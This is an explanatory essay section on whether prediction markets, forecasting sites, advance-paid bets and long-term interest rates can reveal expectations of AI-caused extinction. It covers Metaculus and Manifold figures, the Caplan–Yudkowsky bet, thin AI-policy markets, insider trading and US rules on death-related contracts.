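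Metaculus users don't trade, so they don't have to tie up money. Metaculus scores their forecasts once the answer is known. On an extinction question, they can be scored only if humanity survives, so forecasting as close to zero as possible gives the best score. But a question about 2100 won't be scored until 2100, so most users probably just forecast what they believe.

Its questions are worded differently, and the number of people who answer them varies considerably. jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) covers every cause, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024) covers AI alone, and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) has a deadline that depends on when artificial general intelligence arrives.

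| Question | Figure | People | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 (Manifold) | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| Humans extinct before 2100, any cause (jzima) | 1% | 1,700 | November 2025 |
| AI reduces population below 5,000 before 2100 (lbiii) | 2% | 76 | October 2025 |
| Humans extinct five years after artificial general intelligence (will_aldred) | 2% | 142 | October 2025 |

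The Metaculus figure for AI alone is higher than its figure for all causes combined. The threshold of 5,000 people is slightly looser than extinction, and rounding could hide a small difference, but the more likely explanation is that the groups of 76 and 1,700 forecasters were mostly different people. The gap between 2% on Metaculus and 14% on Manifold is much larger. It could come from differences in who chooses to forecast on each site, or from sceptics on Manifold having no reason to spend mana on a contract that pays in 2100.

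### Bets paid in advance

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays at the start. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at that date.

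The bet is worthwhile for the pessimist if $100 now is worth more to him than the repayment, allowing for the chance that he never has to make it. Let r be the yearly return, after inflation, that he requires for putting off spending. The break-even probability of doom over T years is:

1 − (1 + r)ᵀ × amount received / amount owed

For the 2017 bet, T is 13 years. If r is zero, the pessimist should take the bet only if he thinks the chance of doom is at least 50%. That minimum falls to 35% if r is 2% and to 17% if r is 4%. It reaches zero at about 5.5%, because $100 invested at that rate would double by 2030.

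| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed if humans survive | Yearly interest after inflation | Break-even chance of doom at r = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 in 2030 | 5.5% | 17% |
| Greg Colbourn and a sceptic, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 20% | 42% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 in 2030 | Over 19% | Over 41% |

These percentages show what a purely financial bettor would need to believe, but they are doubtful measures of what the actual bettors believed. In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% after inflation should do that instead, however likely he thinks doom is. Caplan's savings would also be useless after the end of the world, so if he would otherwise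 have saved the $100, his view of AI doesn't affect whether the bet is worth making. He wrote that he was mainly betting on interest rates staying below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky joked that he was betting on doom to prevent it, since Caplan wins all his bets, and he warned readers that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong belief. Other commenters doubted that both men would remember to settle, or that a person expecting the end of the world would reliably repay a debt.

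The 2024 bet involved much more money. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the sceptic put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million and paid his €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn could reasonably accept the bet with an estimate below 42% if he thought the group would use the money to reduce the risk.

Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, says that only Colbourn has taken up his offer since 2017, and that he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. This is some evidence that people make stronger statements about doom than they are prepared to act on, but it is weaker evidence about the probabilities they assign to it. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction would still have a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and may prefer to spend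 the years before 2030 trying to prevent the disaster.

Another solution is to bet on an event that leaves both sides able to collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from two people who think it won't, $200,000 of it from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20% (60/300), assuming a dollar is worth the same to them either way. But money matters less to people who are suddenly much richer, so they should have wanted a probability somewhat above 20%. The bet is about economic growth, so people on either side could think AI very dangerous or quite safe.

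### Interest rates as a forecast

A much larger market may already contain a forecast of AI's effects. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1, and people expect 2% growth and no extinction. The interest rate is then 3%. If they expect 10% growth because of AI, it rises to 11%, since people who expect to be rich want to borrow and spend now. If they expect 2% growth but a 3% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 6%, because people want to save less when they may not live to spend the money.

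In an earlier version of the argument, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues noted that interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Since expecting either a good or a bad outcome raises the rate, even a high rate could not be used to measure fear of extinction alone.

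We can also use the formula to estimate how large a risk must be to have a visible effect on interest rates. Manifold's 14% by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is about 0.2% a year and would raise rates by 0.2 percentage points. A 5% chance over a century would raise them by 0.05 points. Government borrowing and changes in economic policy routinely move long-term rates by more than this. A 25% chance of extinction within ten years would add 2.8 points, which would be hard to miss if most investors believed it. Low rates are therefore evidence that investors don't expect a large danger soon, but they are compatible with most survey and panel estimates.

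Another objection to the argument concerns economic growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly creates new things to buy, such as cures for diseases that are now fatal, people may want to save more to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

Others doubt that anybody behaves as the formula requires. People who expect a disaster may plan for the cases in which they survive, because their plans matter only in those cases. And if a tenth of savers stopped saving because of AI, lenders who weren't worried would supply much of the missing money. The price would therefore depend on who has the money, as it does with Manski's traders.

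### Real money on nearer events

Contracts that pay within a year or two avoid most of these problems. In June 2026, a "no" share on OpenAI announcing artificial general intelligence before 2027 cost about 88 cents on Polymarket. A trader certain there would be no announcement could earn 14% in seven months. Betting against extinction by 2100, which Manifold put at a 14% probability, would earn such a trader only 0.2% a year.

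A contract's rules often describe something narrower or broader than its title. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which gives the Polymarket price as 12% on 3 June, grades the contract C for clarity because it relies on several sources and has no way to settle a disagreement between them. Struct, a site that tracks trading, counted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades. Kalshi, a US exchange, offered a similar contract, and Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed its April prices as 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030. Despite the title, the contract pays if OpenAI says it has achieved artificial general intelligence. The company could say so for publicity, or achieve it without announcing it.

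Contracts on laws have the same weakness. According to Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, one Polymarket contract pays if a new federal law contains any of several restrictions, including limits on using AI for tasks such as dealing with customers. A law that only limited AI in customer service could therefore count as an "AI safety bill". Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* shows that some bans on exporting AI software can count under Kalshi's rules.

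A market's rules can also exclude the most important case. Kalshi had a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After he was killed, the exchange refused to pay traders who had bet on his departure because its rules did not count death, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*.

Traders bet little money on AI policy. They had exchanged $96,465 on Polymarket's safety bill market by June 2026, and open orders totaled $13,492, so a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way. Kalshi's 2025 version, *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, drew $60,589. Kalshi as a whole was handling over $1 billion a week by late 2025, according to NCSL's *Prediction Markets A New Frontier*, but 75–90% of its volume was on sports.

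In a thin market, the published percentage may be a price at which nobody can trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 in trades in November 2026, more than three times as much as the safety bill market had by June. It showed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. "Yes" cost 11.1 cents and "no" cost 96.8 cents, and buying "no" at that price is the same as selling "yes" for 3.2 cents. The 7% was the midpoint between 3.2 and 11.1 cents, so a trader who put the chance anywhere between about 3% and 11% had no reason to trade.

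24/7 Wall St. told investors that the 40% chance of Anthropic pausing its training was "far too high" to ignore because traders had real money at risk. It didn't say how much money was at risk or what counted as a pause, and readers need both to interpret the figure. A contract that pays out on a two-day halt for maintenance measures something very different from one that pays out only if a company stops for safety reasons.

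### Who may trade, and on what

The people who know most about whether Anthropic will pause training are its own employees. If they traded, the price would probably be more accurate, but other traders would lose money to them and might leave. Kalshi's rules for its AI regulation contract bar anyone who holds important non-public information, as well as staff of the agency whose records settle the question. Such rules are hard to enforce. Grigera Naón describes a Polymarket trader who made more than $400,000 by betting on Nicolás Maduro's removal before US forces captured him, and notes that users can trade without publicly revealing who they are. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) covers the exchanges' efforts to stop insiders. A price movement just before an announcement may therefore reflect real information, or may come from someone who wants others to think it does.

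US law also restricts what prediction markets can cover. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, can review contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war or similar activities, and order exchanges to remove them. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts on these subjects and on an individual's death. It would also ban contracts whose outcome can reasonably be expected to depend mainly on someone's death, even if the wording doesn't mention it. The House has not yet voted.

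If the bill becomes law, US exchanges probably won't be able to list the most natural substitute for an extinction contract, a contract on a smaller AI disaster, because it would depend mainly on deaths. Under a Manifold contract that required AI to kill a billion people, a commenter suggested using a disaster on the scale of 9/11 instead, in which AI directly causes at least 100 deaths. Such a contract could pay out and would provide some evidence about the danger. A contract on financial damage from an AI-driven cyberattack might still be allowed, if the regulator doesn't treat the attack as terrorism or war.

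### The record on events that have resolved

The evidence for prediction markets is good where many people trade and the result comes soon. *Prediction Markets*, by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, reports from data in a range of settings that market forecasts are typically fairly accurate and beat most moderately sophisticated alternatives. Elections are the best-known case. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten summarises a comparison of betting markets with FiveThirtyEight, which forecast elections from polls. The markets were slightly ahead from 2016 to 2020, but FiveThirtyEight was slightly ahead once the 2022 elections were included.

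According to the same discussion, these comparisons use forecasts from just before the vote, and there is little analysis of how well anybody predicts nine or ten months out. Most contracts on AI laws run for about a year, so the election comparisons are only moderate evidence that their prices are accurate, and hardly any evidence that a price about 2100 is.

A direct test would be to collect all the AI contracts priced at, say, 10–20% six months before their deadline and count how many paid out. If the prices were accurate, about 15 of 100 such contracts should pay out, and chance would rarely produce fewer than 8 or more than 22. With only 20 contracts, anything from zero to six would be unsurprising, so the test could not distinguish accurate prices from prices twice as high as they should be.

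Someone who wants a market forecast about AI risk is more likely to get a useful one by paying for it. They could choose an event that will resolve within about a year, define it by a loss in dollars, and name a single body whose report will settle it. They could also offer to buy and sell at prices close together, which gives informed people someone to bet against, and accept losing a few thousand dollars to them in exchange for the information.
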